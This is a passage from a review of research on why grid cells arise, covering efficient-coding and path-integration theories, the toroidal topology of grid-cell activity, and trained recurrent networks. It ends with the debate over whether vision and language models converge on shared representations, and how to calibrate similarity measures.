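Efficient-coding theories leave out the need to update position. In these theories, the best code represents position most accurately under constraints, such as firing rates that are low and never negative. That code often consists of place cells. Sengupta and colleagues looked for a code in which nearby positions have similar activity and distant positions have dissimilar activity. They proved that, with unlimited neurons, place cells are the best non-negative solution.

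Some efficient-coding theories do produce hexagonal patterns. One kind derives them by compressing the activity of simulated place cells. In the version by Dordek and colleagues, each place cell is excited at one spot and suppressed in a ring around it, which favours patterns that repeat at a particular spatial scale. If firing rates could be negative, the best pattern in a square room would be a square lattice, but with non-negative rates it is hexagonal. Other theories require small distances across the floor to produce proportional changes in neural activity. Dorrell and Whittington show that this requirement also selects one spatial scale.

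Theories of the first kind need place cells with a suppressive ring, but a simple bump describes real place cells better. A more serious problem is that both kinds produce cells whose lattices fall into two groups, rotated about 30 degrees from each other, while all the lattices in a real module line up. The corridor code explains this failure, since aligned copies share the same blind spots and are wasteful if only accuracy matters.

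Path integration supplies the missing reason for alignment. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, require the code to satisfy

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x) for every position x

Here g(x) is the list of firing rates at position x, Δx is a movement, and W(Δx) is a table of connection weights. The weights may depend on the movement but not on the starting position. In the three-cell module, the firing rates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and the W for a step to the right moves every entry one place along. A compact irregular code has no such W, because each position needs its own rule for updating the firing rates. When Dorrell and colleagues combined this requirement with accuracy and non-negative, bounded firing rates, the best code consisted of hexagonal lattices, in copies that had the same orientation but were shifted in position.

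Whether one module or several are best depends on how the theory measures accuracy. Many theories use a measure that is linear in the similarity between two positions' activity. It continues to reward a code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, and this leads to a single module. Dorrell and colleagues instead used a penalty for similar activity that levels off:

penalty = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

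where d is the distance between the activity for two positions and σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0 to 1 reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.61, while increasing it from 3 to 4 reduces it by only 0.01. The best code therefore concentrates on positions that are still easy to confuse, and several modules with different spacings separate them well.

This choice also reflects how other neurons might read the code. A neuron that adds up the three cells active at position 17 receives a total of 3 there and 2 at position 5. It can single out position 17 only by applying a threshold between 2 and 3, which is a nonlinear operation.

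Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes under each combination of assumptions. When there are fewer neurons than positions to distinguish, and firing rates are non-negative with a fixed overall level of activity, the results are:

| Requirement | Linear measure of accuracy | Nonlinear measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Represent position only | Place cells | Irregular cells with several fields |
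| Also update position from movement | One module of grid cells | Several modules of grid cells |

Tracking position doesn't strictly require a grid code, because place cells are the best solution in all four cases when there are more neurons than positions. Grid cells become the best solution only when neurons are scarce.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. In many separate models, including networks trained to track position, path integration aligns the lattices. But Dorrell and Whittington know of only two theories in which several modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the nonlinear measure that Dorrell and Whittington themselves proposed with colleagues.

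No theory of this type yet explains conjunctive cells. In the equation above, movement changes the connection weights directly, so no cell has to represent the animal's heading. Conjunctive cells have a clear role in the attractor model, but that model describes how a circuit could work and doesn't show that this circuit is the best one.

### Why the activity forms a torus

In the corridor example, each module's activity moves around a ring, because the first cell fires again after the last. On a floor, a module's firing pattern repeats in two directions, so its activity moves over a torus, the surface of a doughnut. As an animal walks in a straight line across the floor, the activity goes around the torus again and again.

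In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that this shape, a torus, follows from the structure of the task. Their principle is that the set of activity patterns a neural population can produce must preserve the structure of the problem it solves. They give two independent arguments for the torus.

The first is about combining movements. Walking three metres north and then two metres east leads to the same place as walking the two metres east first. If the changes in neural activity combine in the same way and are continuous, and firing rates stay within limits, the activity has the structure of a compact, connected Abelian Lie group. All such groups are tori, and two independent directions of movement give a two-dimensional torus.

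The second argument is about distance. The floor is flat, so assume that the surface formed by the activity patterns is also flat, as well as finite and without edges. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates such a surface's curvature K to its Euler characteristic χ, a number that depends only on how the surface is connected:

∫ K dA = 2πχ

On a flat surface, K is zero everywhere, so χ must be zero too. The surface can't be a sphere, which has χ = 2. The only candidates are the torus and the Klein bottle, and the Klein bottle is ruled out because it has no consistent left and right. A torus can have K = 0 everywhere, even though a doughnut looks curved. An example is a video-game screen on which a character who leaves at the right edge reappears at the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom.

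The argument for a torus depends heavily on the assumption that the surface has no edges. Place cells that cover a single room can form a sheet with edges, which is still a usable map. Xu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that a continuous code should have no abrupt breaks, but then the torus follows from the task plus a view about what a good code looks like.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't explain why the firing pattern is hexagonal. Xu and colleagues built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and varied the size of the torus. The cells fired in hexagonal lattices only at intermediate sizes. On small tori their firing was diffuse, and on large ones it was closer to a square lattice. The argument also doesn't address conjunctive cells.

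Attractor models predicted the torus, and neuroscientists then observed it, before Xu and colleagues proposed their principle. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded six grid-cell modules in three rats, using 65 to 149 cells from each module. They treated the firing rates at each moment as a point in a high-dimensional space, surrounded every point with a ball, and gradually enlarged the balls until they merged. Holes that persist over a wide range of ball sizes reveal the shape of the data. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this pattern while the rats foraged.

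That result alone adds little to the discovery of modules, since any set of shifted lattices that covers all the offsets will produce a torus as the animal moves. The results from the other conditions are more informative. On a wheel-shaped track, the lattices of individual cells became distorted, but the torus remained and the cells largely kept their places on it. The torus also persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a room, so the connections within the network probably keep the activity on the torus. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a two-dimensional torus even in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still.

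Two studies suggest caution in inferring a mechanism from these shapes. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic brain activity plays a key role in making the torus appear in the data. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* reports that simulated networks with different attractor geometries produce similar firing maps, so one cannot infer the wiring from a hexagonal map.

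Three-dimensional movement is a harder test. The principle of isomorphism predicts a three-dimensional torus for an animal that fully tracks its position in three dimensions, and most other theories of this kind predict regular, densely packed lattices. But grid cells recorded in three-dimensional space had irregularly scattered firing fields. Other recordings suggest that flying bats reuse a two-dimensional torus and align it with their current plane of motion. Xu and colleagues suggest that bats may not need precise path integration in all three dimensions. This is plausible, but it makes the principle less useful for predicting an animal's code, because researchers would first have to know how precisely the animal needs to track its position.

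### A claim about the task and its costs

Unlike the Platonic explanation, this one depends on what the system has to do. Huh and colleagues argue that the statistics of the world determine the kernel, whatever the system uses it for. But all the codes in the table above represent the same floor, and a rat in a room has both place cells and grid cells, so the world alone does not determine which code a system uses. The grid code is the best option only for a system that must update its position from its own movements, represent many positions accurately with few neurons, and keep firing rates non-negative. Each requirement rules out some of the alternatives, as expected under the contravariance principle.

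The rule that firing rates can't be negative is especially important when comparing brains with artificial networks. Without it, rotating the whole population's activity, as in the earlier example with two neurons, could destroy the lattices of individual cells. The rotated code would represent position just as well, and the system could still update it after each movement. A network whose activations can be negative might therefore perform path integration perfectly without having any unit that looks like a grid cell.

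## Experiments with networks trained to track position

Even if a grid code is provably the best solution, a learning system may not find it. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether learning systems do by training artificial networks to perform path integration and then looking for grid cells among the networks' units. Most of these networks are recurrent, meaning that their units feed back into one another, so activity at one moment affects activity at the next. This lets the network carry an estimate of position forward and update it with each movement.

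### The first grid-like units

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units, each with an activity between −1 and 1. At each time step, the network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates as weighted sums of its units' activity. Training minimised the error in these coordinates, plus a penalty for large input and output weights and a penalty for strong activity. The activity penalty reflected the energy that neurons use to fire.

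The trained network tracked position well, and some of its units were active at the points of a lattice. Others were active in parallel bands, along a wall, or in irregular patches. In square arenas the lattices tended to be rectangular, whereas those of real grid cells are usually hexagonal even in square rooms. In triangular and hexagonal arenas the network's lattices looked more like the real ones. Cueva and Wei suspected that laboratory rats had experienced enclosures of other shapes, and they proposed raising rats in a single square enclosure to see whether square lattices would develop. They concluded that grid cells may be "a natural solution for representing space efficiently".

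In the same year, Banino and colleagues published a larger experiment in *Nature*. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets. It had to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) firing field, instead of coordinates. The network had an extra layer between the recurrent units and the output, and dropout switched off a random half of this layer's units at each training step. Some of these units developed roughly hexagonal firing patterns. Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues later disputed this claim in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023). Dorrell and Whittington mention another concern, that the patterns may be no more grid-like than filtered noise.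 Blurring a map of random numbers produces smooth, fairly evenly spaced blobs, and some of these maps will look like lattices by chance.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues tried to explain such patterns by training recurrent networks whose activity could not be negative. The training targets, like the place cells in Dordek and colleagues' theory, had a suppressive ring, which gives each cell a profile known as a difference of Gaussians. The networks developed a module of clear, aligned hexagonal lattices. A later version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, summarised the finding as showing that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells", and reported that the trained networks fitted neural recordings better than hand-designed models did. The task-constraint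 explanation seemed to have passed a strong test, because networks given the brain's task and its limits on firing had developed the same code.

### How the ring produces a lattice

A corridor can show why the ring favours patterns that repeat at one spatial scale. We can write any firing pattern along a corridor as a sum of waves of different lengths. A network with limited capacity does best to represent the waves that contribute most to its targets. For a target cell with a ring, the strength of each wave is

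F(k) = Aσ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − Bσ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength, A and σ₁ are the height and width of the excitatory centre, and B and σ₂ are those of the suppressive part. The wave's contribution to the similarities between positions is F². Suppose the centre has a height of 1 and a width of 10 cm, and the suppressive part is 20 cm wide. Scaling the values so that uniform activity has a contribution of 1 when there is no ring gives:

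| Wavelength | No ring (B = 0) | Ring at half height (B = 0.5) | Ring at equal height (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform activity | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 130 cm | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 65 cm | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 40 cm | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without a ring, or with a ring of equal height, uniform activity contributes most, so nothing favours a repeating pattern. At half height, the suppressive part is twice as wide as the centre and exactly cancels it overall. This removes the uniform component, and the strongest wave is about 65 cm long. Doubling both widths would double the wavelength to about 130 cm. On a floor, waves of the favoured length can run in any direction. Non-negative activity favours a combination of three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which makes a hexagonal lattice.

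This argument does not involve movement. It explains why a network that must reproduce these targets would develop lattices, whether or not the network performs path integration.

### More than 11,000 networks

*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) measured how often path integration leads to grid cells. The team trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training algorithm, the penalties, the random starting weights and the form of the target. A network passed the path-integration test if its position error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. The grid score is high when a firing pattern matches itself after a 60-degree rotation, as a hexagonal lattice does. The team concentrated on settings close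 to those that had produced grid cells before, which made grid cells easier to find.

Most networks passed the path-integration test, but few had even one grid-like unit. Networks did not develop grid cells when their targets were coordinates or Gaussian place cells. Grids depended on one version of the ringed target, a difference of softmaxes, in which excitation and suppression have equal totals. Sorscher and colleagues had described a ring of equal height in their papers but used the softmax version in their code. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, no grids appeared, as expected from the last column of the table.

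The team also tried other ring heights within the range where the theory permits lattices. Most of these networks scored no better than blurred noise. In a dense search of the most promising part of the range, one run out of 1,086 outscored the softmax networks. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting weights did poorly.

Even the networks that developed grid cells differed from brains. Each developed only one module, and the width of the target place cells determined its spacing. In rodents, the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. These networks cannot explain that ratio because the programmer sets the spacing by choosing the width. Real place cells also vary in size, and many have several firing fields. Networks trained on target cells with these properties tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells.

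### Fine-tuned, unrealistic or built in?

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that the results agreed with their theory, because hexagonal grid cells emerge robustly when the theory predicts them and don't emerge otherwise. On this view, thousands of networks without grids are unsurprising, since most had targets that favour no particular wavelength.

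Part of the dispute is about how finely the width of the target cells must be tuned for grids to appear. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply showed only that grids survive changes in width between 11 and 13 cm. They had varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and found that grids easily disappeared. They repeated the test with networks of 4,096 units, the size used in the reply, and got the same result.

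Whether a network develops hexagonal grids also depends on its training settings. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a network similar to Banino's with a high or low learning rate (the size of each training step) and with strict or loose gradient clipping, which caps unusually large steps. Only a low rate with strict clipping produced hexagonal lattices. At higher rates, four-sided lattices began to appear, and became widespread when the team also removed the clipping. These results count against the claim that grids arise generically. But as Dorrell and Whittington point out, this sensitivity does not refute the theory, because the brain could use the settings that work.

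The realism of the targets is a more serious problem. Real place cells don't have the suppressive ring, and as a population they cluster around borders, landmarks and rewards instead of covering the floor evenly. Gaussian targets would be easier to defend, and Sorscher's group released code in which such targets produced lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues examined this code and found that the lattices were square and lay in a separate layer with 50 percent dropout, not among the recurrent units. Reducing the dropout or changing the learning rate or training algorithm made the lattices disappear, though the network still tracked position well. In the simpler recurrent networks, Schaeffer and colleagues tried Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm, and found no lattices beyond what blurred noise would produce.

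Schaeffer and colleagues said that, more than fine-tuning, they objected to researchers choosing targets that contain the lattice and then presenting the lattice as a consequence of path integration. Their best evidence comes from Sorscher's own group, which had shown that a network with no movement signal can develop grid-like units when it has to reproduce the ringed targets. Li and colleagues also reported grid-like units in a network that could not perform path integration, because it had no memory and estimated its location from single images. Its targets were Gaussian place cells. This result is weaker evidence because the doubts about blurred noise in Banino's network also apply to it.

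The targets produce the hexagons and set their spacing, but path integration still aligns the lattices, as it does in the mathematical theories. The original papers claimed a larger role for path integration.

### Grid cells without ringed targets

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that path integration alone does not constrain a network enough to produce grid cells. In their 2022 paper they listed five requirements that might together do so. Activity must be non-negative, and the rule for updating position must be the same everywhere. The number of positions the code can represent must grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The code must also correct its own errors and spread information evenly across cells.

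A team that included the same three researchers built a network along these lines in 2023. It was self-supervised, so it wasn't trained to reproduce place cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the network learned a separate table of connection weights for each movement, while its activity had to stay non-negative and keep a fixed overall level. Training pushed the activity for different positions apart, made small distances in activity proportional to small distances on the floor, and limited the network's capacity. The network developed several modules, each with aligned lattices. Dorrell and Whittington consider this strong evidence that grid cells are an efficient code for path integration. However, like the mathematical theories, the design can't produce conjunctive cells.

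The requirement to preserve distances can also replace the ring when the targets are Gaussian. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023) rescaled the movement signal so that a step of a given length always changes the activity by the same amount. For example, a 1 cm step north might change the activity by 4 units without rescaling, and a 1 cm step east by 2. To make both changes 3 units, the network treats the step north as 0.75 cm and the step east as 1.5 cm. Hexagonal lattices appeared in several kinds of recurrent network with this rule. The team divided the units into modules in advance, so the modules did not emerge from training.

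Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) went further in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* and removed positions from the training target. They trained a network of 2,048 neurons to predict the next simulated sensory observation from earlier ones that are noisy and partly masked. Half the neurons receive these observations and signals about turning and speed, and the other half receive input only from other neurons. Observations change smoothly across the arena, so neighbouring places provide similar ones. The network also obeys Dale's law, a biological rule under which each neuron either excites all the neurons it connects to or inhibits them all.

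After training, the network had 58 grid-like units, mostly among the neurons without direct input, and 307 place-like units. When the team repeated the training from ten random starting points, the number of grid-like units varied much more (mean 30.0, standard deviation 19.2) than the number of place-like units (mean 299.4, standard deviation 4.9). The team counted a unit as grid-like if its grid score reached only 0.3, far below the 0.8 required in Schaeffer's sweep, so many of the grid-like units may be too irregular to meet Schaeffer's threshold.

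Wang and colleagues then changed one component at a time:

- Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units among the neurons without direct input fell from 58 to 3.
- When each neuron could learn a constant offset to its input, which can replace feedback from inhibitory neurons, no grid-like units remained, but place-like units still emerged.
- Without any movement signal, both types still emerged. The team suggests that the network can infer movement from how the observations change.

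In a separate set of 1,000 runs, the team varied the noise, the masking and how quickly activity decays. With heavy masking, grid-like patterns did not emerge, and place-like units spread to the neurons without direct input.

The network resembles animal brains in some ways. Place-like units appear before grid-like ones during training, as they do in young rodents. In three dimensions, the grid-like units have fields with local but not global order, much like those recorded in flying bats. But the network developed only one module of grid-like units, whereas rodents have several.

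The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives little reason to expect grid cells in a language model, even though they compare their training objective to the next-token prediction used for language models. The comparison suggests that prediction alone might lead to a spatial code, but removing Dale's law nearly eliminated the grid-like units, and language models don't obey Dale's law. Text also doesn't usually change smoothly as its subject moves across a floor.

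### Whether networks rely on their grid cells

A network can contain grid cells without using them to track position. Dorrell and Whittington review two studies, by Schøyen and colleagues and by Pettersen and colleagues, in which standard recurrent networks developed band-like units as well as grid cells. The band-like units seemed to do the path integration, and the networks could still track position without their grid cells.

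Chu and colleagues have since found that the network splits movement across the floor into two directions and tracks each with a separate group of units. Each group works like the ring of neurons that tracks heading, so its units fire in bands. The network then combines the bands into hexagonal lattices because its training objective rewards such lattices. In the attractor model, which fits the wiring that Vollan and colleagues inferred in rats, the grid cells themselves hold the estimate of position. So the networks and the brain may produce the same neural code by different mechanisms.

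A close statistical fit to brain recordings doesn't settle the matter either. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) used linear regression to predict the firing maps of cells in the mouse entorhinal cortex from those of trained networks. Their best networks predicted a mouse's cells almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks of this type have few grid cells and only one module. They suspected that the regression rewards networks for having varied activity, whether or not it resembles the brain's. To measure variety, they used the participation ratio

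PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If four directions each have a variance of 1, the ratio is 16/4 = 4. If one direction has all the variance, the ratio is 1. Across network designs, those with higher ratios also had higher published scores for predicting mouse cells. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this correlation was not strong evidence, although two other groups soon found the same relationship for vision and hearing.

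### Sufficiency and explanation

Training a network can show that a task and a set of constraints are sufficient to produce a code, or that some of them are not sufficient by themselves. The 11,000 networks are good evidence against the claim that path integration generally leads to grid cells, but not against the more careful theory that grid cells are best only when neurons are scarce. The networks in one of Schaeffer's main tests had 1,024 units, and an arena 2.2 metres square contains 484 squares with 10 cm sides. By this rough count, the networks had more units than positions to distinguish, and in that case the theory predicts place cells. Training may also produce a solution that is good enough but not the best.

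A successful network is much weaker evidence about why brains have grid cells, because different objectives can have the same solution. Researchers have obtained grid-like units by training networks to produce coordinates, the activity of ringed place cells, a code that preserves distances, or a prediction of the next sensory observation. At most some of these objectives can be the reason that brains have grid cells. One objective can also have several solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the solution found in the brain depends on its energy use, its number of neurons and the accidents of evolution, while the solution a network reaches depends on the details of its training.

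A reviewer for the journal *eLife* described two legitimate uses of such models in a review of Dorrell and Whittington's article. If we already know the biological constraints, and a network under those constraints develops grid cells when it performs a task, this supports the idea that grid cells serve that task. If we already know the task from animal experiments, we can use the network to help identify the constraints. Critics object when researchers try to do both at once, choosing the constraints because they produce grid cells and then treating the grid cells as evidence about the task.

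Predictions made before the relevant recordings, such as the attractor models' prediction of the torus, avoid this circularity. Wang and colleagues offer one that nobody has yet tested. The lattices of rodents' grid cells break up when experimenters put the walls of a hairpin maze into an open room. In Wang's network, the place cells keep their firing locations when this happens. If the firing locations moved in real animals, that would count against the model, even if its grid cells closely resembled theirs.

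## Comparisons between AI models

Researchers who test the Platonic hypothesis mostly use existing models that different teams built for different purposes, whereas those who look for grid cells usually train networks on a task they choose. Tests of the Platonic hypothesis measure how similar the models' representations are and whether the similarity grows as models improve. The results depend heavily on the measure, and much of the debate since 2024 has therefore been about how to measure similarity.

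### The 2024 evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared vision models with one another. They collected 78 models with different designs, training objectives and training images, and grouped them by how many tasks in a varied visual benchmark each could handle. They then used neighbour scores to compare how the models represented photographs of places. The models that handled the most tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more.

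To compare vision models with language models, the team gave the vision models 1,024 photographs from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. Two models agree to the extent that photographs that are neighbours in the vision model's representations have captions that are neighbours in the language model's. The better a language model predicted text from the web, the more its representations resembled those of vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that were closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

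The vision models that aligned best with language were versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with their captions. When CLIP was trained further to classify images, its alignment fell. So some of the agreement depends on what a model learned from, not only on how capable it is.

The best alignment score in these comparisons was 0.16, meaning that a photograph and its caption shared, on average, 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This score is far above the 0.01 expected by chance but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

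### How large models inflate similarity scores

Better models also tend to be larger, and Gröger and colleagues found two ways that size alone can raise a similarity score. One involves width, the number of entries in each vector. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen vectors are almost perpendicular, so every item is about equally dissimilar from every other. The kernels of two wide, unrelated networks can therefore look alike, with large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and CKA counts this as agreement.

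For n items and vectors of width d, the chance level of CKA and similar global measures is of order d/n. If every entry is an independent random number, linear CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for a width of 192, 0.50 for a width of 1,024 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192, which is about the range of widths in this debate. Real representations usually vary along fewer directions, so their chance levels are lower, but the problem remains. The neighbour score largely avoids it because its chance level, k/(n−1), does not depend on width.

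The other problem is that deeper models get higher scores partly by luck, because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model should match which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best match. A model with 12 layers and one with 24 give 288 pairs, while two models with 40 layers give 1,600. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

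Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest value, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each photograph has a random partner. Use the same shuffle for every layer, recompute all the similarities and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed.
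4. Calculate the calibrated score:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.50, but shuffled captions often give values up to 0.40. The calibrated score is 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. If the same models have a neighbour score of 0.16 and a threshold of 0.02, their calibrated neighbour score is 0.14/0.98, or about 0.14. Shuffling breaks the link between photographs and captions without changing either model's vectors, so any remaining similarity cannot come from that link.

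### The Aristotelian hypothesis

The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 photographs and captions as Huh and colleagues had done. They then calculated how closely each measure of similarity followed the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
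| Procrustes distance (global) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score (local) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Procrustes distance measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern. A version of CKA that considers only small distances showed no alignment after calibration. So the models became more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

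Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Aristotle's interest in relations among things. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since two models with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but models can have the same neighbours and still differ in geometry.

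The original evidence mostly survives the correction, because Huh and colleagues based their case on the neighbour score, which held up. Koepke and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues had found only a weak trend with CKA. The correlation for CKA was still 0.45 after the correction, although Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise in the calibrated scores. Gröger and colleagues' results do undermine later claims of convergence that relied on global measures, and they leave the Platonic hypothesis without good evidence for its boldest claim, that models of different media are coming to share a whole geometry.

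A permutation test can only show that agreement exceeds chance, not how detailed the agreement is. Koepke and colleagues disagree with both earlier papers about the level of detail.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 photographs and captions as queries but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, or galleries. For DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, moving from the original gallery to one of 15 million items lowered the score from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1.

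A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a gallery contains 11 pictures of each of 100 kinds of object. Two models recognise the kinds perfectly but arrange the pictures within each kind in unrelated ways. In both models, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are the ten others of its kind, so the neighbour score is 1. If the gallery grows a thousandfold, to 11,000 pictures of each kind, each model picks ten neighbours from 10,999 candidates, and the expected score drops to about 0.0009 even though neither model has changed. If k, the number of neighbours compared, also grows a thousandfold, the lists again include most pictures of the same kind, and the expected score rises to about 0.91.

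The real data showed a similar pattern. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 percent of the gallery, the score stayed stable as the gallery grew. But 1 percent of a 15-million-item gallery is 150,000 items, too many to count as close neighbours. The original score used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 percent, so they conclude that it measured coarse agreement about broad categories.

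Pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger, denser galleries. The fine structure is therefore consistent within one medium, and the disagreement arises between media. For example, the photographs closest to a picture of a car may show other cars in the same pose, while the closest captions may mention the same model of car from any angle. Both choices are reasonable, but they differ. Many of the matches between vision and language models that remained in the larger galleries were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove.

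A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance in a gallery of that size. Koepke and colleagues accept this but reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their result is strong evidence against the claim that vision and language models already share a detailed representation. If the models are moving towards one, better language models should be more aligned with vision. That trend disappeared with a gallery of one million and k = 10, but it returned when k was 1 percent of the gallery.

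### Newer models, more captions and longer captions

The team also checked whether the trend found in 2024 had continued. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, fitted a line to the models from the 2024 study, and used it to predict the alignment of newer, stronger ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have, so alignment seemed to have levelled off. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but the comparison kept the vision side fixed, so models that improve in both media might still converge further.

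Koepke and colleagues also dropped the assumption that each picture has exactly one caption. They used one dataset with 11 generated captions for each photograph and another with 12 generated images for each caption. Neighbour scores fell as they added more captions or images. With more captions, a caption's nearest neighbour may be another caption of the same photograph, while the vision model has no second photograph to match it. They attribute the fall to the score itself, and a version they adapted to such data stayed stable. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the models disagree.

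Short captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so missing information alone might explain the disagreement. To test this, the team generated captions of up to 500 words for images from the ImageNet dataset. Longer captions increased alignment, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. The team used the scores between pairs of vision models as a realistic maximum. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of this maximum on CKA, but only 51 to 58 percent on representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings.

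The difference arises because a few directions of variation dominate CKA. When the team kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the RSA score between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Agreement between two vision models or two language models did not fall this way, so the weaker directions contain real structure, not just noise.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on coarse structure but disagree on fine structure. Their ImageNet results support this less clearly than the gallery experiment does. Within a single class, vision and language models reached 77 to 85 percent of the maximum on RSA. On the averages of whole classes, they scored 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 scored by the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the agreement between vision models, then, vision and language models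 agreed about as well on fine distinctions within a class as on the classes themselves. The lowest relative score came from ranking all the distances together.

### Why similar data led to different conclusions

Gröger and Koepke mostly disagree about what "local" means. Gröger and colleagues call the ten nearest of 1,024 items a local neighbourhood, in contrast to measures such as CKA, which use every pair. Koepke and colleagues judge a neighbourhood by how similar its members are, and in a sparse gallery even an item's nearest neighbour can be quite different from it. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the local agreement that remained after calibration and the global agreement that disappeared both reflect the same coarse overlap.

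This suggestion doesn't explain why the trend with capability survived in one measure and not in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two differences, the paper adds a global measure that ignores distances and versions of both measures that include distances.

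Their global measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the items. For towns on a map, it would be the shortest set of straight roads between towns that lets a driver get from any town to any other. A tree with n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. Across 204 model pairs of the same kind, this agreement remained after calibration and generally rose with model size, as it did with the neighbour score.

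The team then gave less credit for a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they multiplied each shared link by

w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

where D₁ and D₂ are the two lengths and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, w is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. Such a penalty has to lower the scores. On average, the local score kept 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 percent of its original value at these three settings, and the global score kept 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 percent. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also became weaker as the comparison became stricter, at both scales. Video and text models showed the same pattern.

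So the main contrast may be between which items are connected and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure. But the spanning tree is itself partly local, because it always includes every item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Unsurprisingly, the tree score and the neighbour score were almost perfectly correlated across model pairs (0.968). The image experiments also used only 1,024 pairs, so the objection about sparse galleries applies to them too.

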